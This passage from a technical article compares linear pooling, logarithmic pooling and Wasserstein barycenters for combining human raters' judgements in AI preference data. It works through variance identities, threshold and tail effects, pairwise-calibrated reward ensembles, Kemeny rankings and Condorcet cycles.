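In the second case, the logarithmic pool gives a 3 a probability of 100%, although each rater gave it only 25%, because it is the only score that neither rater ruled out. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) calls this the veto effect, and notes that no rater has a veto under the linear pool. A veto makes sense when a probability of zero reflects knowledge. Neyman imagines a monster under one of three beds. One person has looked under the first bed and another under the second, and each divides nearly all the probability equally between the two beds they haven't checked. The logarithmic pool correctly puts about 95% on the third bed, while the linear pool puts only 50% there. But a rater who gives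 a score of 5 no probability may simply have strict taste, which is little reason to let them overrule everyone else.

A very low probability has a similar effect to a zero. In an example from *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2022), one expert gives an outcome 0.1% and another gives it 50%. The linear pool gives it about 25% and the logarithmic pool about 3%. Neyman and Roughgarden defend the lower figure on the assumption that the experts are calibrated, meaning that outcomes they give 0.1% happen one time in a thousand. Nobody can check that assumption for a rater who is reporting a taste.

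For bell curves of equal width, the logarithmic pool and the barycenter coincide. Taylor and Meng plot two normal distributions with means of −0.15 and 0.15 and standard deviations of 0.1. The linear pool has two peaks. Quantile averaging produces a single normal distribution around 0, again with a standard deviation of 0.1, and so does the logarithmic pool. With unequal widths, all three rules differ. For the earlier pair of normal distributions, one with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5 and the other with mean 4 and standard deviation 1.5, the results are:

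| Rule | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 3 | 1.5 |
| Logarithmic pool | 2.2 | 0.67 |
| Barycenter | 3 | 1 |

The logarithmic pool weights each normal distribution's mean by the inverse of its variance, so the pooled mean is closer to the more confident rater's mean. The barycenter averages the means without weighting them by confidence.

Suppose any probability the barycenter places between two neighbouring scores on a five-point scale is split between them so as to keep the mean. The result can then differ from the linear pool only if some raters are at least two points apart at some quantile level. If raters are never more than one point apart at any level, the split gives each score the total weight of the raters who were there. In the third case, for example, dividing the barycenter's 10% on 3.5 equally between 3 and 4 gives 45% and 55%, exactly the linear pool.

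If the raters' distributions are identical, all three rules return that distribution unchanged, so the raters' agreement doesn't increase confidence, even where it should. Neyman describes a coin whose chance of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Two forecasters each see a different flip, both flips come up heads, and each forecaster gives the next flip a 2/3 chance of heads. Someone who saw both flips would say 3/4, but all three rules give 2/3 when they pool the two forecasts.

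### The variance identity

The linear pool and the barycenter always have the same mean. To draw a score from the linear pool, we can pick rater $i$ with probability $w_i$ and draw from that rater's distribution, so its mean $\mu$ is the weighted average of the raters' means. This is also the barycenter's mean. The variances differ by exactly the Fréchet variance:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{linear pool}) = \mathrm{Var}(\text{barycenter}) + \text{Fréchet variance}$$

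To prove this, write the variance of the linear pool in terms of the raters' quantile functions:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{linear pool}) = \sum_i w_i \int_0^1 \big(Q_i(t)-\mu\big)^2\,dt$$

Let $Q$ be the barycenter's quantile function, which is the weighted mean of the $Q_i$. At each level, split the gap between a rater and the overall mean into two parts, $Q_i - \mu = (Q_i - Q) + (Q - \mu)$, then square it and average over raters. The cross term is $2(Q-\mu)\sum_i w_i(Q_i - Q)$. It vanishes because the raters' weighted deviations from their own mean sum to zero, which leaves

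$$\sum_i w_i \big(Q_i(t)-\mu\big)^2 = \big(Q(t)-\mu\big)^2 + \sum_i w_i \big(Q_i(t)-Q(t)\big)^2$$

Averaged over all levels, the first term on the right is the barycenter's variance and the second is the Fréchet variance.

We can check this with raters A and B from the earlier example. A is torn between 1 and 2, and B between 4 and 5. Their linear pool puts 1/4 on each of 1, 2, 4 and 5, so its variance is (4 + 1 + 1 + 4)/4 = 2.5. The barycenter puts 1/2 on each of 2.5 and 3.5, so its variance is 0.25. The Fréchet variance is 2.25, and adding it to the barycenter's variance gives the linear pool's variance, 0.25 + 2.25 = 2.5.

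Cooke (2022), in *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence*, splits the variance of the linear pool another way, into the average of the raters' variances plus the variance of their means. For A and B, these parts are also 0.25 and 2.25, but the two splits agree only when the raters' distributions are shifted copies of one another. Otherwise, Cooke shows, the variance of the quantile average is smaller than the average of the raters' variances.

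Suppose one rater is certain of a 3 and another gives 1 and 5 equal probability. Their means are equal, and their average within-rater variance is 2. The linear pool puts 1/2 on 3 and 1/4 on each of 1 and 5, with a variance of 2. The barycenter puts 1/2 on each of 2 and 4, with a variance of 1. The remaining 1 is Fréchet variance, which arises because the raters disagree about how uncertain to be. The barycenter therefore removes disagreement about spread and shape as well as location.

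For the linear pool, a similar split holds for many measures of uncertainty besides variance. A proper scoring rule scores probability forecasts so that forecasters have no reason to report anything but their true beliefs. Krüger (2024), in *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool*, shows that under any such rule, the linear pool's uncertainty is the average uncertainty of the individual forecasts plus a measure of their disagreement.

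Krüger also proves that the linear pool is the most central distribution under a family of distances. One of these is the distance associated with the ranked probability score, which compares cumulative probabilities and so treats a 1 as further from a 5 than from a 2. Producing a Wasserstein barycenter therefore takes more than accounting for the order of the scores. The method must also average the scores at each cumulative probability, rather than the cumulative probabilities at each score.

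### A model of a large panel

A simple model uses separate parameters for within-rater spread and between-rater disagreement. Rater $i$'s distribution is $N(m_i, s^2)$, so all raters are equally unsure. The means $m_i$ come from $N(m, t^2)$, where $t$ is now the standard deviation of the means, not a quantile level.

The barycenter of normal distributions averages their means and their standard deviations, which in a large panel gives $m$ and $s$. A draw from the linear pool starts with a random rater, which contributes a variance of $t^2$, and adds that rater's own uncertainty, which contributes $s^2$. Therefore

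$$\text{barycenter} = N(m,\, s^2) \qquad\quad \text{linear pool} = N(m,\, s^2+t^2)$$

The Fréchet variance is $t^2$. The barycenter keeps the within-rater spread $s$ and drops the disagreement $t$, while the linear pool keeps both. On a scale from 0 to 100 with $s = 10$ and $t = 15$, the barycenter has a standard deviation of 10 and the linear pool has one of about 18. Recruiting more raters makes the estimate of $m$ more precise but doesn't narrow either distribution.

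The linear pool is the distribution of scores we would get by asking people chosen at random. The barycenter describes an imaginary person with average views and typical uncertainty. Each discards something, as three panels of two raters show:

| Panel | Linear pool | Barycenter |
|---|---|---|
| One certain of 1, one certain of 5 | half on 1, half on 5 | certain of 3 |
| Both torn between 1 and 5 | half on 1, half on 5 | half on 1, half on 5 |
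| Both certain of 3 | certain of 3 | certain of 3 |

We can't tell two firm camps from two undecided people using the linear pool alone, or from agreement on a 3 using the barycenter alone. Reporting the Fréchet variance with the barycenter solves the second problem, because the variance is 4 for the two firm camps and 0 when the raters agree on a 3.

The two methods differ more when each person gives only one judgement, as in most preference datasets. If each recorded score is a single draw from the rater's distribution, the linear pool of a large panel is still $N(m, s^2+t^2)$, but the barycenter is a single point and loses the within-rater spread too.

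A pooling rule can also keep part of the disagreement. Taylor and Meng propose angular averaging, which draws a sloping line across the raters' cumulative curves and averages the points where it crosses them. A horizontal line gives the barycenter, and a vertical line gives the linear pool. The mean is the same at every angle, and any angle short of vertical gives a smaller variance than the linear pool. If the distributions are shifted copies of one symmetric, single-peaked shape, the variance rises steadily as the line turns from horizontal to vertical. The angle can be chosen from past data if there is a known outcome to score it against, but judgements of taste have no such outcome.

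The difference between the two directions disappears if we take medians instead of averages. Taylor and Meng show that, for an odd number of continuous distributions, the median curve is the same whether we take it vertically, horizontally or at an angle, so the Wasserstein median is also the pointwise median of the cumulative probabilities.

### Which uses can tell them apart

A reward model trained on scores with squared error learns only their mean. The linear pool and the barycenter have the same mean, so they lead to the same reward model, and a developer who uses only mean scores gains nothing by computing a barycenter. The logarithmic pool can lead to a different reward model because, as Taylor and Meng note, it doesn't generally preserve the average of the means. Rounding a barycenter to whole scores can also shift its mean, unless the rounding rule prevents this.

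The two methods do differ in the probability they give of a score passing a threshold. Suppose the scores measure harm, and a developer blocks any answer with more than a 5% chance of a score of 75 or above. For the large panel with $s = 10$, $t = 15$ and $m = 50$, that chance is 0.6% under the barycenter and 8.3% under the linear pool, so only the linear pool leads to a block. If $m = 80$ instead, the barycenter gives the higher chance, 69% compared with 61%. In this model, removing the disagreement moves the probability towards 0 if the mean is below the threshold and towards 1 if it is above.

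The two methods can differ greatly on tail risk when only a few raters expect an extreme outcome. If nine raters are certain that an answer has a harm score of 0 and the tenth is certain that it has a score of 100, averaging their probabilities gives a 10% chance of extreme harm. The barycenter puts all the probability on a score of 10, which no rater gave.

For smooth distributions, the barycenter's probability density at each quantile level is the harmonic mean of the raters' densities at that level. This kind of mean stays close to the smallest number. In Cooke's example, 0.01 and 0.99 have a harmonic mean of about 0.02 and an ordinary mean of 0.5. *Flexible Model Aggregation for Quantile Regression* (Fakoor, Kim and colleagues, 2021) analyzes the far tail when one of two distributions has a heavier tail than the other. The linear pool's tail shrinks at the same rate as the heavier one,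 while the quantile average's tail shrinks faster, under a mild condition on the heavier distribution. A scale from 0 to 100 has no infinite tails, so for ratings this result is only a guide to scores near the ends.

Non-linear utilities matter because the harm from an answer need not be proportional to its score. Suppose the loss is the square of the harm score. With one rater certain of 1 and another certain of 5, the expected loss is 9 under the barycenter and (1 + 25)/2 = 13 under the linear pool. The difference of 4 is again the Fréchet variance. For any convex loss $u$, meaning one that rises ever more steeply as harm increases or at least never less steeply, the loss of an average is at most the average of the losses:

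$$u\Big(\sum_i w_i Q_i(t)\Big) \le \sum_i w_i\, u\big(Q_i(t)\big)$$

This holds at every level, so the expected loss is never higher under the barycenter than under the linear pool. For a concave utility, such as one with diminishing returns to helpfulness, expected utility is never lower under the barycenter than under the linear pool. A developer who ranks answers by this expected utility will therefore treat a divisive answer more favourably with the barycenter than with the linear pool, even when the disagreement should not be ignored.

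With soft labels, the training loss itself can settle the choice. The usual loss is cross-entropy, which penalises a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the label. If $q$ is the model's distribution and the raters' distributions serve as separate targets, the total loss is

$$-\sum_i w_i \sum_k p_i(k) \log q(k) = -\sum_k p_{\text{lin}}(k) \log q(k)$$

The training objective depends on the raters only through their linear pool, and the best possible $q$ is that pool. A developer who trains on everyone's labels separately has therefore chosen the linear pool, perhaps without noticing.

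Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures the extra cross-entropy loss from predicting with one distribution when outcomes follow another, and it changes if we swap the two. The linear pool minimises the average divergence when we predict with the pooled distribution and outcomes follow the raters' distributions. Krüger notes that the logarithmic pool minimises it when these roles are swapped.

A developer who wants to train a model towards the barycenter has to compute it first and use it in place of the raters' labels. A model that learned it perfectly for the raters who scored 1 and 5 would give both scores zero probability, so its cross-entropy loss on them would be infinite, compared with 0.69 per score for the linear pool. This is a serious fault in a model meant to predict what people will say, but not in one meant to produce a compromise score. Yes–no labels need separate treatment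 because no label lies between yes and no.

### What each rule guarantees

Each rule has a formal property that sets it apart from the other two:

| Property | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool | Barycenter on one scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pools each event separately | yes | no | no |
| Commutes with Bayesian updating | no | yes | no |
| Preserves shape | no | only for some shapes | yes |

Under the linear pool, the pooled probability of any event depends only on the raters' probabilities for that event. If the event is "a score of at least 4", we average the raters' probabilities of a 4 or 5. A developer can therefore merge the scores into "good" and "not good" before or after pooling and get the same result. Koliander, El-Laham and colleagues (2022), in *Fusion of Probability Density Functions*, prove that only linear pools have this property for continuous distributions. For discrete outcomes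 such as scores, Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, cite a similar theorem, which states that with three or more outcomes, the linear pool is the only rule that has this property and also returns the raters' distribution when they all agree.

The barycenter's probability for an event depends on more than the probabilities the raters give that event. Suppose one rater is certain of a score of 1 and the other is certain of 5. The barycenter puts all its probability on 3, so the pooled probability of a score of at least 4 is 0. If the first rater is instead certain of 3, the barycenter puts all its probability on 4, and the pooled probability is 1. In both cases, the first rater gives a score of at least 4 no chance and the second is sure of it. The results differ because the pooled probability also depends on how far below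 4 the first rater's score lies.

The logarithmic pool's distinctive property, external Bayesianity, concerns new evidence. Suppose all the raters learn the same fact and update by Bayes' rule, multiplying the probability of each outcome $k$ by the likelihood $\ell(k)$ of the evidence and rescaling. We can update each rater and then pool, or pool first and update the result. With the logarithmic pool the order makes no difference, because the weights sum to one:

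$$\prod_i \big(\ell(k)\,p_i(k)\big)^{w_i} = \ell(k) \prod_i p_i(k)^{w_i}$$

*Composite Bayesian inference* (Roche, 2019) cites Genest's theorem that this is the only rule that meets two conditions. The first is that updating before pooling gives the same result as updating afterwards. The second is that, apart from rescaling, each outcome's pooled probability depends only on the raters' probabilities for that outcome.

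Suppose two people are estimating the score that an expert panel gave to a medical answer. One can't decide between 1 and 3, and the other can't decide between 3 and 5. Both then learn that the score is at least 3.

| Rule | Pool, then update | Update, then pool |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 2/3 on 3, 1/3 on 5 | 3/4 on 3, 1/4 on 5 |
| Logarithmic pool | certain of 3 | certain of 3 |
| Barycenter | certain of 4 | 1/2 on 3, 1/2 on 4 |

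The barycenter starts with probability 1/2 on each of 2 and 4. Updating it rules out the 2, so all the probability moves to 4. If the two people update before their judgements are pooled, the first becomes certain of a 3 and the second remains undecided, so half of the pooled probability is on 3. This inconsistency matters when raters are estimating a fact they might later get evidence about, but much less when they are reporting how much they like an answer, because they are then not estimating a common unknown.

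A developer can't easily find a rule that both pools event by event and commutes with updating. Koliander and colleagues compare ten pooling rules, not including the barycenter, and only dictatorship, which copies one rater and ignores the rest, does both.

Quantile averaging preserves the shape of the raters' distributions when they all belong to one location-scale family. Such a family is a set of distributions that differ only by shifting and stretching, such as all normal distributions. Each rater's quantile function then has the form $Q_i = a_i + b_i L$, where $L$ is the family's basic quantile function. The weighted average is $\sum_i w_i a_i + \big(\sum_i w_i b_i\big) L$, which belongs to the same family. Fakoor and colleagues cite another theorem of Genest's, that quantile averaging is the only rule with this property among those that compute each pooled quantile from the raters'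 quantiles at the same level.

The linear pool fails the test because averaging two well-separated bell curves gives a curve with two peaks. The logarithmic pool passes for normal distributions but not in general. For two equally wide Laplace distributions, each with a sharp central peak, it gives a curve with a flat top between the two centres.

Fakoor and colleagues caution that preserving shape is useful only if the shape is right. If forecasters report normal distributions merely for convenience, their quantile average will also be normal, even if a normal distribution fits poorly. A bounded rating scale also distorts shapes near its ends. A rater who thinks an answer is excellent can't go above 5, so their distribution is more lopsided than that of a rater who thinks the answer is middling. The two distributions still have a well-defined barycenter, but they have no common shape for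 it to preserve.

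## What happens with pairwise choices and rankings?

Most preference data are choices between two answers. With only two outcomes and one distance between them, a barycenter gains almost nothing from taking distance into account. With fixed support, it reduces to the median of the raters' probabilities, or to majority vote if each rater casts a single vote. Rankings of three or more answers involve several distances, but their barycenter may not be unique, because a group can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A even when each rater's preferences are consistent.

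### Two outcomes at distance 1

Suppose raters compare answers A and B. Put "B is better" at 0 and "A is better" at 1, and let $p$ be a rater's probability for the second outcome. To turn this distribution into one with probability $q$ at 1, we have to move $|p-q|$ of the probability over a distance of 1. Squaring a distance of 1 changes nothing, so

$$W_2^2(p,q) = |p-q| = W_1(p,q)$$

With fixed support, the barycenter is therefore the $q$ that minimises $\sum_i w_i\,|p_i-q|$. As with the Wasserstein median, this $q$ is the weighted median, here of the raters' probabilities.

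If each rater casts one vote, every $p_i$ is 0 or 1, and the median is whichever value has more than half of the votes. Majority vote is therefore a fixed-support Wasserstein barycenter. In their 2026 survey of alignment and social choice, Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent developers reduce their raters' votes to majority labels before training. The majority label is the same for a 51% majority as for a 99% one, and in a tie every $q$ from 0 to 1 is a minimiser. Ties are common in small panels. Four raters drawn from an evenly divided population split two against two 37.5% of the time.

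If we instead square the W1 distance between the distributions, we minimise $\sum_i w_i\,(p_i-q)^2$, and the best $q$ is the weighted mean, which is the linear pool. So for pairwise choices, "the Wasserstein average" could mean either the majority verdict or the vote share, depending on what we square.

Suppose three raters give A probabilities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.95:

| Rule | Pooled probability for A |
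|---|---|
| Linear pool | 0.583 |
| Fixed-support barycenter | 0.6 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.658 |
| Majority vote, if each rater votes for the likelier answer | 1 |

The logarithmic pool takes the geometric mean of the odds. The odds here are 0.25, 1.5 and 19, and their geometric mean is 1.92, which gives a pooled probability of 1.92/2.92, or about 0.658. The three pools give similar results in this case, but they respond differently to changes. If the third rater's probability falls from 0.95 to 0.65, the median stays at 0.6, while the linear pool drops to 0.483 and now favours B.

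### What could a label of 1/3 mean?

With free support, the barycenter can also use points between 0 and 1. The raters' quantile functions jump from 0 to 1 at the levels 0.8, 0.4 and 0.05, so averaging them gives:

| Levels | Raters at 1 | Average | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.05 | none | 0 | 0.05 |
| 0.05 to 0.4 | one | 1/3 | 0.35 |
| 0.4 to 0.8 | two | 2/3 | 0.4 |
| 0.8 to 1 | all three | 1 | 0.2 |

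Three quarters of the probability is on labels that no rater could have chosen. If each rater casts one vote and seven of ten vote for A, the barycenter puts all its probability on the point 0.7, which no rater could have chosen either.

We could read 1/3 as a one-in-three chance that A is better. The barycenter is then a distribution over probabilities, and we have to take its mean to get a single probability for A. That mean is 0.583, which the linear pool gives directly. If we instead round each point to the nearer outcome, we get the fixed-support barycenter, which puts 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6 on A.

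Alternatively, 1/3 could mean a weak preference for B. Some datasets record strength of preference. If we rescale HelpSteer3-Preference's scale to run from 0 to 1, its weakest preferences, −1 and 1, fall at 1/3 and 2/3. But a developer with such data should pool the recorded strengths directly, because a probability doesn't measure strength of preference. A rater who gives A a 20% chance of being better is unsure which answer is better, and may expect the difference to be large either way.

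A nearly even split of votes doesn't always mean that two answers are close in quality. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) distinguishes comparisons that are hard because the answers are close from those that are hard because the difference is hidden, as when a fluent answer contains a subtle error. Both kinds can produce the same split, and collecting more votes doesn't reveal which kind a comparison is.

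A tie is the one intermediate label that people often choose when they can. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) reports votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. Voters declared ties in 35% of votes between unrelated models and 44% of those between versions of the same model. Placing ties at 1/2 gives a three-point scale with distances that a barycenter can use. However, the barycenter of two raters with firm and opposite preferences would then be a tie with certainty. The placement also assumes that a tie means something midway between the two preferences. When voters did choose between versions of the same model, their choices were more one-sided than the models' overall scores predicted, so a tie and a narrow preference are not interchangeable.

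### Pairwise calibration keeps the vote share

In 2025, Halpern and colleagues proposed a target that, unlike majority vote, preserves the vote share. Their method replaces the single reward model with an ensemble, a set of reward functions $r_1,\dots,r_k$ with weights $\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_k$ that sum to one. Each function ranks the answers to a prompt $x$ in its own way. The ensemble's share for answer $y_1$ over $y_2$ is the total weight of the functions that rank $y_1$ higher:

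$$\hat p(x,y_1,y_2) = \sum_j \alpha_j\,\mathbf 1\big[r_j(x,y_1) > r_j(x,y_2)\big]$$

Let $p^*$ be the share of the population that prefers $y_1$. The ensemble is $\varepsilon$-pairwise calibrated if the squared gap $(\hat p-p^*)^2$, averaged over prompts and pairs of answers, is at most $\varepsilon$.

An ensemble with one reward function per person would match every share perfectly, but it would be as large as the population. The main theorem is that for any $\varepsilon$, an ensemble whose size is of order $1/\varepsilon$ can keep the average squared gap between its shares and the population's to at most $\varepsilon$, however large the population. If we draw $k$ people at random and use their preferences as the reward functions, the sample share for any pair has mean $p^*$, the population share, and variance $p^*(1-p^*)/k$, which is at most $1/(4k)$. The expected average squared gap is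 therefore at most $1/(4k)$, so at least one sample has a gap that small. For a typical error of ten percentage points, $\varepsilon$ is 0.01 and 25 functions are enough.

The theorem shows that a small ensemble exists, but not how to find it. Halpern and colleagues prove that finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is NP-hard, even for one prompt with known vote shares. They also prove that we can remove reward functions with extreme views without losing much calibration, but this result offers little protection against such functions when disagreement is common. A function is an outlier if its rate of disagreement with a random rater exceeds $\beta$ times the lowest achievable rate, plus a margin, and the theorem limits the outliers' total weight to $1/(\beta-1)$. In MultiPref the average majority is 63%, so even the best single function disagrees with about 37% of judgements. With $\beta=3$,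 the threshold is above 100%, so no function can count as an outlier.

The experiments used ensembles of eight reward models, trained on four datasets. Human raters supplied the judgements for MultiPref, HelpSteer2 and a set of Reddit summaries, while the judgements for the fourth dataset came from other models' scores. Each new reward model was trained to correct the error left by the earlier ones. On prompts held out from training, two to four models matched the vote shares better than the best possible single deterministic reward model, which always picks the majority's choice. Gains tapered off at around six models.

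That baseline, the hard-vote barycenter, is weak in this test because it always predicts a share of 0% or 100%, while the test measures closeness to the true share. Two reward functions that always contradict each other predict an even split on every pair, which is closer to the true share than the baseline's prediction whenever the majority is below 75%. A single Bradley–Terry model can also predict shares between 0% and 100%. The experiments therefore show that a small ensemble can recover information that majority vote loses, but they don't show that only an ensemble can recover it.

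Matching every pairwise share still doesn't determine what people think of a larger set of answers. Write *abc* for the ranking with *a* first and *c* last. Every pair splits evenly in a population where half rank three answers *abc* and half *cba*, and also in one where half rank them *bac* and half *cab*. But *b* is nobody's favourite in the first population and the favourite of half the people in the second. Halpern and colleagues note that only richer questions, such as rankings, can recover this information.

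### Rankings and the Kendall distance

The usual distance between two rankings is the Kendall distance, the number of pairs they put in opposite orders. The distance between *abc* and *bca* is 2, because they order *a* and *b* differently, and also *a* and *c*, but both put *b* above *c*. We can use this distance as the ground cost and look for the distribution over rankings with the least average transport cost to the raters' distributions.

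Suppose rater $i$ gives one ranking $\sigma_i$. There is then only one transport plan from a pooled distribution $q$ to that rater, because all the probability has to end up on $\sigma_i$. Its cost is $\sum_\sigma q(\sigma)\,d(\sigma,\sigma_i)$, where $d$ is the Kendall distance. Averaging over raters and changing the order of the sums gives

$$\sum_i w_i \sum_\sigma q(\sigma)\,d(\sigma,\sigma_i) = \sum_\sigma q(\sigma)\Big[\sum_i w_i\,d(\sigma,\sigma_i)\Big]$$

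The bracket is the average distance from $\sigma$ to the raters' rankings. Rankings with the smallest average distance are called Kemeny rankings, after John Kemeny, who proposed them in 1959. The whole sum is a weighted average of the brackets, so the barycenters are exactly the distributions $q$ that put all their probability on Kemeny rankings. With only two answers, the Kemeny ranking is the majority's choice, as before.

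We can find a Kemeny ranking from the vote shares for every pair of answers, without full rankings. *Dimensionality Reduction and (Bucket) Ranking* (Achab, Korba and Clémençon, 2018) shows that the transport cost from a distribution to a single ranking depends only on the probability that each answer ranks above each other one. If the majorities are consistent and no pair is tied, the Kemeny ranking is unique and follows them. Otherwise the search can be hard. *Robust Consensus in Ranking Data Analysis* (2023) notes that finding a Kemeny ranking is NP-hard in general, while the Borda count provides a quick approximation. The difficulty concerns long lists. With four answers, as in CoVal, a computer can check all 24 rankings.

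A Kemeny ranking behaves like a median. If more than half of the raters give the same ranking, that ranking is the only Kemeny ranking, however the others rank the items. *The Squared Kemeny Rule for Averaging Rankings* (Lederer, Peters and Wąs, 2024) studies Kemeny's neglected alternative, which squares the Kendall distances and behaves more like a mean. If 70% of the weight is on one ranking and 30% on another, and the two disagree about ten pairs, the squared rule produces a ranking that agrees with the larger group on seven of those pairs and with the smaller group on three.

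### A group that goes round in a circle

Suppose three raters give the rankings *abc*, *bca* and *cab*. The Kendall distances from every possible ranking are:

| Ranking | To *abc* | To *bca* | To *cab* | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *abc* | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| *bca* | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| *cab* | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| *acb* | 1 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| *bac* | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| *cba* | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

All three raters' rankings are Kemeny rankings, so any mixture of them is a barycenter. This includes the equal mixture, which is the linear pool, and any distribution that puts all its probability on one rater's ranking, such as *abc* or *bca*. Choosing *bca* puts *b* above *a*, although two of the three raters prefer *a*.

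Each rater is consistent, but the majority preferences form a Condorcet cycle: two thirds prefer *a* to *b*, two thirds prefer *b* to *c*, and two thirds prefer *c* to *a*. No rule that treats all raters and all answers alike can select a single ranking here. If we rename *a* as *b*, *b* as *c* and *c* as *a*, the raters just swap rankings with one another, so any argument for *abc* is equally an argument for *bca*. Squaring the Kendall distances still leaves a three-way tie, with totals of 8 for each of the raters' own rankings and 11 for each of the others. Minimising the average squared W1 does give a unique answer, which puts a third of the weight on each rater's ranking. As with two outcomes, this is the linear pool.

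If we pool each pair separately by majority vote, we get three labels that contradict one another: *a* beats *b*, *b* beats *c* and *c* beats *a*. No distribution over rankings could make all three certain. The linear pool avoids this problem because its pairwise probabilities come from a distribution over the raters' rankings.

A reward model gives each answer one number, so it can't represent a cycle. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that some set of rewards agrees with every majority if and only if there is no Condorcet cycle, provided no pair is exactly tied. A developer can still fit a Bradley–Terry model when there is a cycle, but *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that the result can depend on which pairs the raters compared. Suppose two-thirds of raters prefer *a*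 to *b*, two-thirds prefer *b* to *c*, and two-thirds prefer *c* to *a*. If they compare all three pairs equally often, the fitted rewards are equal, and the model predicts an even split on every pair. If they compare only *a* with *b* and *b* with *c*, the fitted odds are 2 to 1 for each pair, which multiply to 4 to 1 for *a* over *c*. The model then predicts that 80% prefer *a* to *c*, when only a third do.

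Pairwise calibration can match every vote share in this case with three equally weighted reward functions, one for each rater's ranking. Clémençon and Irurozki (2026), in *Beyond Kemeny Medians*, propose a summary that is more detailed than a single ranking but simpler than the full distribution. They divide the rankings into groups, find a Kemeny ranking for each group, and weight it by the group's share of the rankings. Using one group gives an ordinary Kemeny ranking, and using a separate group for each distinct ranking gives the linear pool. They choose the groups with a decision tree, trading detail against the number of rankings available to estimate each group's Kemeny ranking.

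If the aim is to choose an answer rather than summarise opinions, another option is a maximal lottery, a probability distribution over answers that no other distribution beats on average in majority comparisons. For the cycle, it selects *a*, *b* and *c* with probability 1/3 each. But if one answer beats every other by majority, the lottery always selects that answer, as Halpern and colleagues explain in their survey. It therefore ignores a 49% minority when there are only two answers.

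### How common are cycles?

Liu and colleagues prove that if at least three raters rank the answers independently at random, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of answers grows. This remains true if some answers are more popular than others, within fixed limits. Cycles are rare with only three answers. When Liu and colleagues drew the population shares of the six possible rankings at random, about 6% of the draws produced a cycle. Real raters share standards and respond to the same flaws, which should make cycles rarer than in these models.

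The largest collection of human votes, from Chatbot Arena, contains only faint signs of cyclic preferences. Xing analysed 15,001 votes between 32 language models and measured the share of variation in their win rates that no set of scores could reproduce. This cyclic part was 4.2%, compared with an average of 2.5% in simulations with sampling noise alone. The excess was statistically significant, but the best-fitting scores lost only 0.0034 bits of information per comparison. Using 1.8 million votes, Bakshi and colleagues found that statistical models that allow cycles predicted new votes hardly any better than those that don't. Cycles also need not involve the best option. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) examines a selection of Arena models in which GPT-4 beat every other model, even though the win rates didn't fit a complete ordering.

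These results concern whole language models, with votes pooled over many prompts. Pooling could hide cycles within single prompts, and Xing notes that it could also create cycles. Measuring how often a group's preferences over answers to one prompt are cyclic requires several people to compare all the answers to that prompt. In *TASTE*, Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) collected such data for graphic design by having panels of five professional designers compare every pair of four AI-generated images for each prompt. No designer's own choices formed a cycle, so any cycle in a panel's majority preferences must come from disagreement between designers.

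## How much does the result depend on the cost between outcomes?

The linear pool uses only the raters' probabilities, but the barycenter also needs a ground cost, which sets how far apart the outcomes are. Different costs can produce opposite answers from the same judgements. On a scale from 1 to 5, the distance between scores is an obvious starting point. For outcomes without numbers, such as the ways a language model can respond to a risky request, somebody has to choose the distances.

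### Refuse, hedge or comply

Suppose a model can refuse a request, hedge with a cautious partial answer, or comply. Of two equally weighted raters, one is certain that it should refuse and the other is certain that it should comply. The linear pool puts half the probability on refusing and half on complying, regardless of the cost between outcomes.

For the barycenter with fixed support, we only have to compare three numbers. Each rater has a single outcome, so all the pooled probability has to travel there. The average cost of a pooled distribution is therefore a weighted average of the costs of its outcomes:

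| Ground cost | Refuse | Hedge | Comply | Best distributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared distance, with the outcomes at 0, 1 and 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | certain of hedge |
| Plain distance, same positions | 1 | 1 | 1 | every distribution on the three |
| Equal cost of 1 between any two outcomes | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | any mixture of refuse and comply |

When the cost between outcomes is plain distance, the best pooled distributions are called Wasserstein medians. Carlier and colleagues show that the median is never unique when there are only two raters, with equal weight and different distributions.

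Hedge has the lowest average cost in the first row only because the distance is squared. Let $c$ be the cost between refuse and comply, and $h$ the cost between hedge and either of them. Hedge has an average cost of $h$ and each extreme has $c/2$, so hedge wins if $h < c/2$. If the cost obeys the triangle inequality, as many costs do, going directly from refuse to comply never costs more than going through hedge. Then $c \le 2h$, and hedge can at best tie. Squared distance violates this inequality, since two steps of length 1 cost 2 in total while one step of length 2 costs 4.

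If hedge is at distance $a$ from refuse and $b$ from comply, and these two are $D$ apart, it wins under squared distance when

$$a^2 + b^2 < D^2$$

Every position strictly between the extremes on a line satisfies this condition. In a space with more dimensions, hedge can lie too far to the side to satisfy it.

Even when the cost is the same between every pair of outcomes, the barycenter differs from the linear pool. If each rater picks one outcome, the average cost of an outcome is proportional to the share of raters who picked something else. The barycenter therefore puts all its probability on the most popular outcome, just as it follows the majority when there are only two outcomes.

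### Scores that are only ranks

An ordinal scale orders outcomes without fixing the distances between them. Raters may agree that a 5 is better than a 4 without agreeing that the step from 4 to 5 is as large as the step from 3 to 4. A developer who decides that top answers are exceptional might relabel the scores 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 as 1, 2, 3, 4, 9.

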